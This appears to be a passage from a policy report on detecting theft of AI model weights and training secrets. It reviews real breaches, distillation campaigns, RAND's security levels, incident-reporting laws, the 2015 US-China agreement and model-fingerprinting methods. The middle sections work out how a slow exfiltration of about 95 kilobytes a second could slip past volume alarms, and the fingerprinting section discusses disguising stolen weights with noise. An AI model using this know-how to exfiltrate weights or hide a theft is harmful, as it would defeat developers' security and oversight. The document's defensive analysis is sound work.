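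These accounts contain no sign that the group obtained the weights, and Anthropic said it had found no evidence of activity beyond the vendor's environment. The group could put questions to the model, as a customer can, and would have lost that ability when Anthropic closed the account or moved the model. A state would still find such access valuable, because it could use the model to look for security flaws or collect its answers for distillation.

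David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Fortune that if a random chat group could breach the model, China must already have done so. His reasoning is somewhat plausible, since a capable state has more resources than a few hobbyists. But Lindner offered no evidence of a Chinese intrusion, so his claim is an expert's guess.

### Two breaches at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies and has more than 10,000 customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026 (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October. Investigators from the security company Palo Alto Networks attributed that breach to a well-known criminal group that was after money. The group took account and billing information and "secrets", meaning credentials that let people and programs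 use a service.

The second began at a supplier, a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. Criminals attacked the supplier on 23 October and reached the machines the next day. They ran their own program on them and gained access to internal data, billing records, datasets and other AI-related data. Fireworks' account does not mention model weights, but "AI-related data" could include them. Many of the models that Fireworks runs have weights that anybody can download.

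Notion, a workplace software company that used Fireworks, says Fireworks notified it on 2 November and told it on 6 November that intruders might have reached customer data. The first notice came 27 days after Fireworks discovered the first breach on 6 October. There is no public information on how long the first intruder had access before that discovery, or on who noticed either breach.

Fireworks connects the breaches with a wave of "LLMjacking", in which criminals hijack a company's access to AI models and resell it. Google's investigators have seen such thefts cause more than $100,000 in charges in one day. A victim would almost certainly notice a bill that large before long. Copying a file adds almost nothing to a bill, so the quick discovery of LLMjacking is weak evidence of how soon a developer would notice a spy.

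### Distillation leaves its records with the victim

In distillation, every question passes through the developer's own service, so the developer can keep a record of it. The developer has no comparable record when a thief copies a document and reads it elsewhere. In February 2026 Anthropic used its service records to accuse three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying its models' abilities through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

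| Accused company | Exchanges counted by Anthropic |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |

The three minimums add up to about 16.5 million exchanges, which is consistent with the overall figure. The campaigns were hard to see partly because 16 million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts average fewer than 700 per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed. Anthropic had to find the pattern across accounts, from shared network addresses, payment details and similar questions.

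Anthropic caught the largest campaign, MiniMax's, while it was still running. This counts as timely detection even on the strict reading of effective verification, and no other case here clearly does. However, the detection came after millions of exchanges, and Anthropic's count excludes any campaigns it failed to recognise. The identification of the companies also rests on Anthropic's own analysis of data that outsiders cannot fully inspect.

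A developer that holds the records may still not be the first to check them. Bloomberg reported in January 2025 that, the previous autumn, Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people they believed to be linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's service. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI and its cloud provider at the time, told OpenAI. It is unclear from the report whether OpenAI had already seen the same activity. Few other outsiders would have had Microsoft's view of the traffic.

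### No confirmed theft of weights by a state

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a leading developer's model weights. This is some evidence that such thefts are rare, since copying out weights is harder to hide than copying a page of notes.

But a theft becomes a publicly confirmed case only if someone detects it, recognises what was taken, traces it to a state and makes it public. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has a 50% chance of happening once the previous one has. Then one theft in 16 would become a confirmed case. If states had stolen weights ten times, the chance that the public would know of none would be (15/16)¹⁰, or about 52%. If one theft in four became public, that chance would fall to about 6%. The absence of a confirmed case is therefore weaker evidence that no theft has happened if thefts rarely become public.

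The cases above give little reason to assume that companies will notice a theft, that they will disclose it, or that prosecutors can link it to a government. Microsoft did not notice when its signing key was stolen. OpenAI kept a break-in from the public for more than a year, and its executives thought they had no duty to disclose it. Such duties depend on the kind of company and the kind of data. Prosecutors had Ding's files and messages but failed to prove a link to the Chinese government.

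Confirmation is also slow. The public learned of Ding's theft in March 2024, more than 21 months after the first upload, so a similar theft begun in early 2025 might only now be becoming public. A government that knows a model was stolen may also keep silent to protect its source.

### Who found them, and how late

Outsiders exposed the larger theft at Google, the Microsoft intrusion and the use of Mythos. xAI found the copying it alleges, and Anthropic found the distillation it described. A sixth case, Microsoft's warning to OpenAI, is ambiguous. For F5, the OpenAI forum and both Fireworks breaches, the public record does not show who noticed first. Even if the six cases with a known finder were a fair sample, they would be too few to estimate a rate.

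The known thefts are a biased sample of all thefts. Each became public because of an investor filing, a trial, a lawsuit, a reporter or a warning to customers. Like breach statistics, they leave out thefts that nobody caught.

Google and Microsoft learned from outsiders of thefts that their own monitoring had missed, which counts against the strict form of the ceiling thesis. But in each case the thieves helped expose themselves. Ding advertised, Storm-0558 used its stolen key on the victim's customers, and the Mythos users talked to reporters. A state that copied a model and ran it in secret would do none of these things.

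| Case | Access began | When and by whom found | Others told | Taken or used | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F5 | Not public | 9 August 2025; finder not stated | Justice Department by 12 September; public 15 October | Source code, information on security flaws | Start date; who noticed |
| Microsoft, email | By 15 May 2023 | 15 June 2023, by the State Department | Microsoft 16 June; other victims from 19 June; public in July | Email | Exact start date |
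| Microsoft, signing key | Unknown, possibly 2021 | 26 June 2023, by Microsoft after the State Department's call | Public in July 2023 | A secret key | How and when it was stolen |
| Linwei Ding, Google | 21 May 2022 | About 29 December 2023, after an outside tip; a smaller upload by 8 December | FBI 5 January 2024; public in March | Documents on chips and data centres; no weights identified | Who sent the tip; whether anyone else received the files |
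| Xuechen Li, xAI (alleged) | 25 July 2025 | 11 August 2025, by xAI | Lawsuit later in August | Confidential files | Whether anyone else received the files |
| OpenAI forum | Early 2023 | By April 2023; finder not public | Staff and board April 2023; public July 2024 | Staff discussions; no weights | How long the hacker was inside; the hacker's identity |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026, reportedly | About two weeks later, through reporters | Public in April | Use of the model; no sign of stolen weights | Whether Anthropic already suspected |
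| Fireworks AI, first breach | Not public | 6 October 2026; finder not stated | Notion 2 November | Account and billing data, credentials | Start date |
| Fireworks AI, second breach | 23–24 October 2026 | Not public | Notion warned of possible customer data access 6 November | Datasets, internal and billing data; weights not mentioned | What the "AI-related data" included |
| Distillation of Anthropic's models | Not clear | By February 2026, by Anthropic | Public in February | Models' answers; no weights | Campaigns that Anthropic missed |
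| Suspected distillation of OpenAI's models | By autumn 2024 | Autumn 2024, by Microsoft | OpenAI, by Microsoft; public January 2025 | Models' answers; no weights | Whether OpenAI had already noticed |

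## What AI developers can see and what they must report

A leading AI developer should be better able than the average company to notice a theft of model weights, because the files are very large and can be kept in a few closely watched places. It has no such advantage with algorithmic secrets. The expectation about weights is based mostly on engineering arguments and stated policy, since no leading developer appears to have published a measured detection rate. A developer that does notice a theft often has no legal duty to report it.

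### Why weights are easier to watch

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with more than 30 security and AI experts. It assumes that the most capable models take up terabytes and will keep growing, which makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. Most staff also don't need to read a whole file of weights, because they can query or adjust a model through software that doesn't expose the weights. An attempt to read the entire file is therefore suspicious in itself.

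A developer can set an alarm to go off when an unusual amount of data leaves the network. It can also limit how fast data leaves, which slows a large transfer even if staff take hours to act on an alert, as they did at OpenAI in July 2026.

Alarms and limits protect only the copies of a model that they cover. RAND considers five settings in which a model needs protection: training, research, the company's own use, a public service, and the premises of a customer that runs the model itself. In the last setting, the logs may belong to that customer. RAND warns that thieves can take the weights from a less secure extra copy, however good the other defences are. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry task force on protecting AI, reported that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, but expected this to become rarer. Someone can carry a laptop out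 of the building without sending anything over the network.

### A terabyte in 122 days

A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up about one terabyte, or 10¹² bytes. To copy it out in a day, a thief would have to send about 12 megabytes a second, which should stand out on a machine that normally sends little. But the median espionage intrusion in Mandiant's 2025 cases lasted 122 days. Spread evenly over that time, the flow is much smaller:

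10¹² bytes ÷ (122 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 95 kilobytes a second

An ordinary video stream uses more bandwidth than that. If the transfer were spread over 393 days, the BRICKSTORM average, the rate would fall to 29 kilobytes a second. According to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), compression shortens such transfers, in some cases from months to days.

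An alarm triggered only by sudden surges could therefore miss a slow theft. A running total of data sent would be more useful, because the thief has to move the whole file at any speed. At 95 kilobytes a second, about 8 gigabytes leave each day and about 246 gigabytes in 30 days. A developer that knows how much data its machines needed to send might notice that much extra, but it would have to keep the totals for longer than many organisations keep their logs.

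A limit has to be very low to rule out slow theft. For copying the terabyte to take more than a year, the total flow, including legitimate traffic, must stay below 32 kilobytes a second. That may be feasible for machines that only store or train models, but probably not for a public service, which has to send answers to its customers.

Suppose a service sends 100 gigabytes a day and the developer limits outgoing data to that amount. A thief who could use the whole limit would need ten days to copy the one-terabyte model, while a thief who could use only 1% of it would need 1,000 days. If the service grew to 10 terabytes a day and the limit rose with it, a thief could copy the model in ten days using 1% of the limit. One overall limit therefore protects a popular service's model poorly, and the developer would need tighter limits on the machines that can reach the weights.

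The experts RAND consulted disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. They may have disagreed partly because they had different systems in mind, since a limit that causes little trouble in a storage vault would severely disrupt a busy chatbot.

A limit also gives other alarms more time to detect an intruder. If a developer had a 1% chance of noticing an intruder on any given day, its chance would be 13% within 14 days and 71% within 122 days. The 1% is only an illustration, and a real intruder may be easiest to notice in the first days. An incomplete copy of the weights is much less useful than a complete one, so a developer that noticed halfway through could still prevent most of the loss, which would satisfy even the strict reading of effective verification.

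### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorts defences into five levels according to the attackers they are meant to stop. Its report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the scheme to algorithmic secrets, which RAND calls algorithmic insights. The levels are cumulative, so the table lists examples of the monitoring each one adds.

| Level | Attacker (people, time, budget) | Monitoring added for weights | Monitoring added for secrets |
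|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur, days, $1,000 | A log of access to sensitive files | Software that watches key computers and the network for intruders |
| 2 | One professional, weeks, $10,000 | Logs of all sensitive use; tracking of copies | Screening of the internet addresses that computers look up |
| 3 | Ten professionals, months, $1 million; or an insider | Automatic checks for unusual activity, human review, decoys | Document tracking; alerts on unusual staff behaviour |
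| 4 | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Logs protected by hardware; delays that leave time for review | Planted false information; tags that follow files |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, years, $1 billion | Supervised access on an isolated network | Little new monitoring; isolated sites and vetted staff instead |

Level 4 covers ordinary operations by the leading state hackers. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can mount more than 100 of these a year. Level 5 covers the few operations that such a state considers most important, which might include the theft of a leading model.

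At each higher level, RAND makes more pessimistic assumptions about what a developer can see. The first level includes a log of access to the weights, but continuous automatic checks for unusual activity begin only at the third. By then, RAND also assumes that the attacker may be an employee, or may have studied the system for longer than its builders. From the fourth level, RAND no longer trusts ordinary software at critical points and has hardware protect the logs, because an intruder who controls the software could otherwise tamper with them.

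RAND defines the levels by the attacks that a system can probably thwart, and gives no detection probability for any level. A system can block an intruder without anyone noticing, or raise an alarm about one that it fails to stop. The system that raises the alarm might be more useful for a no-theft pledge, because monitors can't investigate a failed attempt that nobody noticed.

The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed about the highest. Some believed that level 3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

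### Secrets that fit in a message

A five-page description of a training method is about 15 kilobytes of plain text. At the rate in the example above, it would leave the network in less than a fifth of a second. Developers could not block it with a limit on outgoing data without also blocking email.

Much of this knowledge can leak without crossing the network. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a single training recipe can exist as code, in internal documents and in its developers' memories, and each form can leak in its own way. Participants in their 2025 workshop of 20 experts considered human sources the most serious threat, including employees who accidentally reveal information in conversations or conference talks. An overheard phone call would not appear in any log, but some participants warned that it could leak an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind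 most current language models.

The report found no strong link between how valuable a secret is and how easy it is to protect. Some of the most important secrets are also the shortest, so a company cannot rely on what the researchers call a natural "size defense". Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. A thief who obtained everything a leading developer had learned in a year might therefore need only about a third as much computing power. The thief would still need chips, data and engineers, whereas a copy of the weights can be used almost at once.

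Since volume alarms do not help, the researchers rely mainly on compartments, which divide information so that few people know any complete set of secrets. Compartments chiefly prevent theft, but they can also make it easier to notice. If only twelve people need a document, the company has reason to question a thirteenth who opens it, whereas if everybody can read everything, the same access looks like curiosity.

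Some other measures aim directly at detection. Software can learn how each employee normally works and flag departures from the pattern. Developers can require staff in sensitive posts to take holidays, during which colleagues may notice irregularities they had hidden. Developers can also plant false details, known as canary traps, and look for them elsewhere. A trap works only if the false detail resurfaces, and a state laboratory that uses a stolen method privately may never reveal it.

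These measures burden employees in ways that limits on weights largely do not. At level 4, employees face restrictions on travel, remote work and social media, and must report relationships. Experts mostly agreed that such measures help but are expensive, and disagreed about whether the secrets were worth it. The researchers say that even with all of these measures, an employee planted by a foreign state remains difficult to detect. The reply that AI developers watch more closely than other companies is therefore much weaker for secrets than for weights.

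### Stated policy and measured performance

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, requires large developers to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer. Developers may not make materially false statements about following the framework, but they may remove details that would endanger their security or trade secrets.

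Such descriptions do not always claim protection against states. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced stricter security, including early limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Anthropic aimed this standard at criminals and other non-state attackers. It excluded state programmes that target the company with novel attacks or recruited insiders, although these are the attackers that matter most for a no-theft pledge.

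The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI defines "non-state external threats" as roughly ten professionals working for several months with up to €1 million, which is almost exactly RAND's level 3. Its glossary has no matching definition for state hackers. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises the code as requiring an adequate level of cybersecurity against unauthorised release, access or theft throughout a model's life.

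Developers who sign the code must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. The report must describe which attackers the company is defending against, what it has done to stop them, and how its measures compare with guidance such as RAND's. The company must also include any available reviews by outside security firms. European officials may therefore know more than the public, which receives at most a summary without sensitive details.

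Few outside assessments are public. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading developers were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4 and some well below the rest. This was a personal estimate and is now a year and a half old. Thiergart was also leading an effort to bring American developers up to level 5, which was a reason to stress how far they still had to go. If the estimate was right, most developers then lacked the defences that RAND considers necessary against routine state operations.

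The slow discoveries at OpenAI and Google are less reassuring than the policies, but neither case involved a theft of weights, and developers may monitor those much better. Under RAND's level 4, developers regularly try to steal their own weights, both manually and automatically. If nobody warned the monitoring staff, the share of these attempts they noticed would be the most direct measure of a developer's detection rate.

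### What the law requires after a theft

If a developer notices a theft, those who monitor a no-theft pledge still need to learn of it. California, New York and the European Union have all written rules on reporting serious AI incidents, and all three sets of rules mention stolen weights.

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their removal, counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The duty applies to every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, although a law firm's summary, Davis Wright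 Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), describes it as a duty of large developers.

New York's law has the same trigger. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the developer to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has happened or having good reason to believe so. The report goes to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office can also write further reporting rules, so the duty might become broader. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

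Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* notes that New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. California's law has no such express limit and may cover developers elsewhere.

Both states also require reports of harm from a "catastrophic risk", which can include more than $1 billion in damaged or lost property. The loss has to come from something a model did, such as committing a theft without meaningful human supervision. A theft of a model by human hackers would not normally qualify, even though the model could be worth more than $1 billion.

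The EU code goes further because it requires reports even when there is no injury. A developer that signs it promises to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the exfiltration of weights, within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The first report must give the start and end dates of the incident, or the best approximations available, so the AI Office could in principle calculate how long the theft went unnoticed. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.

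| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Voluntary |
| When stolen weights are reportable | If someone dies or suffers bodily injury | If someone dies or suffers bodily injury | If the theft is a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
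| Public? | No; anonymous yearly summary from 2027 | No; anonymous yearly summary from 2028 | No; confidential |

The code binds only developers who sign it. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026. The Act's definition of a serious incident lists harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property and the environment, but does not mention stolen weights. Because the code gives the Act's definitions precedence, a developer might argue that a quiet theft was not a serious incident, although the code's explicit mention of exfiltration would count against that argument.

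### Thefts that no authority would hear of

If a foreign state copied a model's weights and used them only for its own research, neither American law would require the developer to report the theft, because nobody would have been hurt. This would be true even if the developer detected the theft on the first day and knew who was responsible.

| What the developer has detected | Report due in California or New York? | Report due under the EU code? |
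|---|---|---|
| Copied weights, nobody hurt | No | Yes |
| Copied weights, later used to injure someone | Yes | Yes |
| A copied training method | No | Unclear |
| Distillation through customer accounts | No | Probably not |
| A break-in, with no sign of what the intruder took | No | Only if it is a serious breach or the developer reasonably suspects one |

The New York column assumes that the RAISE Act is already in force. In the second row, the duty to report would begin only after the injury, perhaps years after the theft, and only if the developer learned that its stolen model had played a part. It is unclear whether the EU code covers the copied training method, because the code defines exfiltration as access to weights "or associated assets" without specifying those assets. Unpublished code stored beside the weights might qualify, but a conversation between researchers almost certainly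 would not.

The two state laws would not have required OpenAI to report the 2023 break-in at its internal forum, or Google to report Ding's theft, because neither incident is known to have involved model weights or injuries. Companies can still have other reporting duties. F5, for example, had to tell its investors about the theft of its source code.

Shorter reporting deadlines would change little. If a theft goes unnoticed for 122 days, a developer in New York would have to report it by day 125 and one in California by day 137. The condition that somebody must die or be injured limits reporting far more than this 12-day difference, because it excludes thefts that injure nobody.

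A report made to a state may also never reach the federal government. California's Office of Emergency Services and its attorney general may pass reports on but don't have to, and New York's office has similar discretion. The yearly summaries combine incidents and leave out names, so they could not support an accusation against a particular country. For most thefts of AI technology, the US government therefore depends on the developer deciding to call the FBI. Google did so about Ding, but OpenAI did not after its 2023 breach.

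## Discovery of theft by governments, security firms and model comparison

In 2025, outsiders were the first to report about a third of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated, so they may notice a theft that the victim has missed. Intelligence agencies and security firms can examine a thief's servers and messages, and researchers can test whether a new model derives from another company's weights. Both kinds of evidence can make detection more likely than if only the victim were looking. But outsiders have little to examine if a state keeps a stolen model or method to itself, and they often need the victim's logs to establish what the state took.

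### Servers, messages and other victims

Hackers usually send their commands through intermediate servers, which they rent or hijack, and often bring stolen files back the same way. If the police seize such a server, its records may list every network it was in contact with, including those whose owners suspect nothing. In 2011 the security company McAfee obtained the logs of one server and identified about 70 victims in 14 countries. The logs showed whose networks the hackers had entered and for how long, but McAfee could not say what had happened to most of the data.

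Intercepting a thief's communications can reveal a theft even if the victim's own monitoring misses it. The Dutch press reported in 2018 that the Dutch intelligence service had broken into a Russian hacking group's network in 2014 and warned the United States when the group attacked the State Department. Interception or an informant may be the only way to learn that a state laboratory is using a stolen training method.

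Investigators can also use evidence from one victim to find others. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) lists clues the American security company used to connect intrusions, such as distinctive tools, shared servers, language settings in malicious programs and the hours at which the hackers worked. If a program found at one company contacts an unusual address, other companies can search their records for the same address. In the Microsoft email intrusion, one customer's alert similarly led investigators to 21 other affected organisations.

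Evidence from other victims helps only once somebody has noticed the first intrusion. A state that considered an AI developer important enough could write new tools and rent new servers for a single operation, and such evidence would then be no help. Hackers can also plant false clues, although FireEye believes their mistakes often expose the attempt.

### Why an agency may keep quiet

An agency that warns a victim may lose its source, because the thief can infer from the victim's response that someone is watching. FireEye describes a group that had relied heavily on the same tools since 2009. After a report exposed one of the most common of these tools in late 2014, the group developed replacements, some with features to avoid detection. An agency reading such a group's internal messages would have more to lose, and might prefer to keep watching rather than warn the victim, perhaps to learn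 who receives the stolen files.

Governments can also keep quiet about theft for diplomatic reasons. In June 2016, nine months after China promised to stop commercial cyber theft, an unnamed senior US official said the government was still assessing whether China was fully complying, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). The evidence may have been inconclusive, or the government may not have wanted to disturb talks that the same official said were going well.

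A theft that a government agency discovers but keeps secret can still count as detected under the standard of effective verification, provided the government uses the knowledge in time, for example to prepare sanctions or complain in private. But the government would struggle to persuade other countries without showing its evidence, and a developer that isn't told about the theft will leave the security gap open for the next one.

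### What the 2015 agreement promised

The closest precedent for a no-theft pledge is the agreement that Presidents Obama and Xi announced on 25 September 2015. They agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by cyber means. The agreement covers trade secrets and other confidential business information, but only if the thief intends to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage (full wording quoted in Conventus Law, 2015).

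This condition left much spying outside the agreement. Reuters noted that the agreement did not prohibit hackers from taking information about government or military projects, even through a private contractor. A government accused of stealing an AI model could similarly say that it wanted the model for defence. FireEye had already found thefts of navigation technology, which has both military and commercial uses, hard to classify without knowing how the thief used the data. The agreement also covered only "cyber-enabled" theft, so it did not apply to an employee who carried documents out of the building.

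The agreement had modest provisions for checking compliance. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*, each side promised to answer the other's requests for information about malicious cyber activity promptly. Senior officials would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had answered. A government could therefore ask about a theft it had already discovered, but the agreement gave it no new way to detect thefts.

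### Fewer detected intrusions

FireEye, which then owned Mandiant, looked for an effect of the agreement by counting break-ins. Between early 2013 and mid-2016 it identified 262 compromised networks, which it attributed to 72 groups it suspected of operating in China or supporting Chinese state interests. Of these networks, 182 belonged to US organisations and 80 to organisations elsewhere.

The monthly number of intrusions fell steeply, from more than 60 in February 2013 to a handful in April 2016, according to a news report reposted by the blog China Watch Canada (2016). Softpedia's *Chinese cyber-espionage operations at an all-time low* (2016) puts the number at no more than ten in any month of 2016, and Reuters reported a 90% fall in two years.

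The agreement cannot have started this decline, which began in mid-2014, more than a year earlier. FireEye credits Xi's military reforms, public exposure of Chinese hacking and pressure from Washington, which had indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014. A further drop came before Xi's visit in September 2015, while the United States was threatening sanctions. The threat may have influenced both the hacking and the promise.

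The figures probably also exaggerate the fall in new break-ins. FireEye counted the intrusions active in each month, so one that lasted five months appears five times. On average, the number of active intrusions equals the number of new break-ins per month multiplied by their average length in months. Mandiant's median dwell time, for intruders of all kinds, fell from 205 days in 2014 to 99 in 2016. If Chinese intrusions also became half as long, a 90% fall in active intrusions would require only an 80% fall in new ones.

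Late discovery also makes the counts for the most recent months too low. With a median discovery time of 99 days, more than half of the intrusions that began in April 2016 would still have been undiscovered when FireEye published its count in June. This bias explains little of the earlier decline, because FireEye had about two years to find the intrusions that began in mid-2014.

### Restraint or better concealment

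Even a real fall in detected intrusions could mean either fewer break-ins or a smaller share detected, since the number detected is the product of the two. These hypothetical figures show how different combinations can produce the same count.

| Situation | Break-ins | Share detected | Number detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Restraint | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| Better concealment | 100 | 6% | 6 |
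| Some of each | 30 | 20% | 6 |

According to Reuters, FireEye and other security companies saw Chinese government-backed hackers increase their spying on political and military targets in countries such as Russia, Japan and South Korea. If the hackers had simply learned to hide, sightings would probably have fallen there too. The increase therefore suggests that at least some groups had changed targets. However, they may have taken more care in the United States, where being discovered had come to have more serious consequences.

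Some groups continued. FireEye saw 13 groups break into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. One group had used the same tools and servers against chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States since mid-2014. FireEye lists ten recent sets of corporate intrusions but does not report seeing trade secrets leave the network in any of them. In some, the hackers had gathered files, apparently to copy them out. A monitor would have had very little proof of the thefts that the agreement prohibited, despite ample evidence of break-ins.

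US officials later concluded that China had broken its promise. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. The next month the Justice Department charged two hackers whom it linked to China's Ministry of State Security, and Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said their conduct violated the 2015 commitment. China denied the accusation.

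According to the indictment, the hackers' group had since about 2014 been breaking into companies that manage other firms' computer systems. If so, part of the campaign took place while FireEye's count was falling. The public accusation came more than three years after the promise, though the government may have known of violations much sooner. The episode gives some support to both explanations, because some groups seem to have held back or moved elsewhere while others continued in ways that were harder to detect.

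### Testing whether one model derives from another

If a thief publishes a stolen model, outsiders can examine the model itself. A model's weights are numbers that start out random and are adjusted many times during training. A model built on another's weights keeps traces of them, whereas models trained from separate random starts have unrelated weights, even if they give similar answers.

Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, look for these traces in the lists of numbers that represent words inside each model. They calculate the rotation that best turns one model's lists into the other's. This is usually close to no rotation or a simple reordering if the models are related, but looks random if they are unrelated. They can therefore calculate how likely such a close match would be by chance.

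They compared their method, MDIR, with four others on LeaFBench, a collection of models of known origin. The table gives the share of related models that each method detects when its false alarms are limited to 1% of unrelated models.

| Method | Related models detected |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 37.4% |
| REEF | 63.4% |
| HuRef | 94.3% |
| PDF | 99.2% |
| MDIR | 100% |

A thief could try to hide the theft by adding random noise to the weights. When Zhang and Goldstein did this to two small models, scores on a general-knowledge test fell almost to the level of guessing, while the signal that MDIR measures stayed above 99% of its maximum. Adding enough noise to hide the theft would therefore ruin the model. Zhang and Goldstein accept that some more elaborate disguises might escape detection.

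Another tool, described in *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a model's roughly 15 gigabytes of weights and compares this sample with a database of known models. It identified the right parent for all 13 derived models in the main test and raised no false alarm in 107 comparisons of unrelated models. If the comparisons are treated as independent, the calculation used earlier for security tests shows that these results are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a detection rate as low as 79% and a false alarm rate as high as 2.8%.

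Even a low false alarm rate matters when investigators test many models. At a rate of 1%, testing 1,000 unrelated models would produce about ten false accusations.

An accused company might also say that the other side copied from it. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a third model of the same family. Two models adapted separately from one parent usually differ from it in unrelated ways, but the parent and one adapted model differ from the other adapted model in partly the same ways. Using this asymmetry, the researchers correctly identified the parent in 95.3% of decisions about pairs of language models.

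### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

In July 2025 a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model on Qwen2.5-14B, whose weights Alibaba had published. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) contains the accusation and introduced the method listed above as PDF. For each layer of a model, the method measures how widely the numbers are spread in four matrices that help the model relate words to one another. This gives four curves from the first layer to the last. The correlation between two models' curves shows how closely they rise and fall together, and a correlation of 1 is a perfect match.

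The correlation between Pangu and Qwen averaged 0.927 across the four curves, compared with 0.3 to 0.7 for most pairs of models. Yoon and colleagues concluded that Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen, meaning it had used Qwen's weights as the starting point for a larger model with a different design.

Huawei's research division denied this in a statement reported in Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*. It said that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips. Alibaba did not immediately comment, and Reuters could not find out who was behind HonestAGI.

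The accusers also pointed to an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's published code (zhangxinyue, 2025). Huawei answered that some of its code followed common open-source practice and that it had properly licensed and marked all such components, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. Reusing code is different from reusing weights, so the notice is weak evidence about how Huawei trained the model.

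The correlation deserves more weight, because the method did well on LeaFBench. But models within the Qwen family reached correlations of up to 0.9 with one another, not far below 0.927. HonestAGI's analysis disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub, and Bin Adil and Aamir complain that no neutral party could rerun the analysis during the dispute. Zhang and Goldstein later tested Pangu themselves and list it among models of unclear origin.

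Although anyone could download both models, the public dispute ended without agreement on whether Huawei had copied Alibaba's. Even proof of copying would not have shown the kind of theft a no-theft pledge would forbid, because Alibaba had given the weights away. The argument was about credit, licences and whether Huawei had described its work honestly.

### A similarity of 0.99 that meant nothing

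A similar accusation in South Korea collapsed within weeks. On 1 January 2026 the head of Sionic AI, a start-up, claimed that Solar Open 100B, a model by the Korean company Upstage, was derived from a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The evidence was a similarity of 0.99 between certain scaling numbers, which make up only a few millionths of the two models' weights.

The measure, called cosine similarity, is high for almost any two lists of positive numbers when the numbers are all about the same size. For example, the lists (1.0, 0.9, 1.1) and (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although one goes up where the other goes down. Their correlation, which is calculated after subtracting each list's average, is −1.

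Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* made this correction, and the similarity fell from 0.99 to about 0.01. On the corrected measure, a model known to derive from Zhipu's scored close to 1.0, while an unrelated Microsoft model scored 0.02. Sionic AI withdrew its earlier technical conclusion and noted that these few numbers could not settle the question either way.

Upstage defended itself with its own records. Its chief executive showed training logs and saved intermediate versions of the model to about 70 people from industry and government on 2 January, Digital Today reports. A government accused of theft could clear a domestic company in the same way if it let outsiders see such records. Refusal would prove little, because an innocent company may also want to keep its training methods secret.

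### Comparing answers instead of weights

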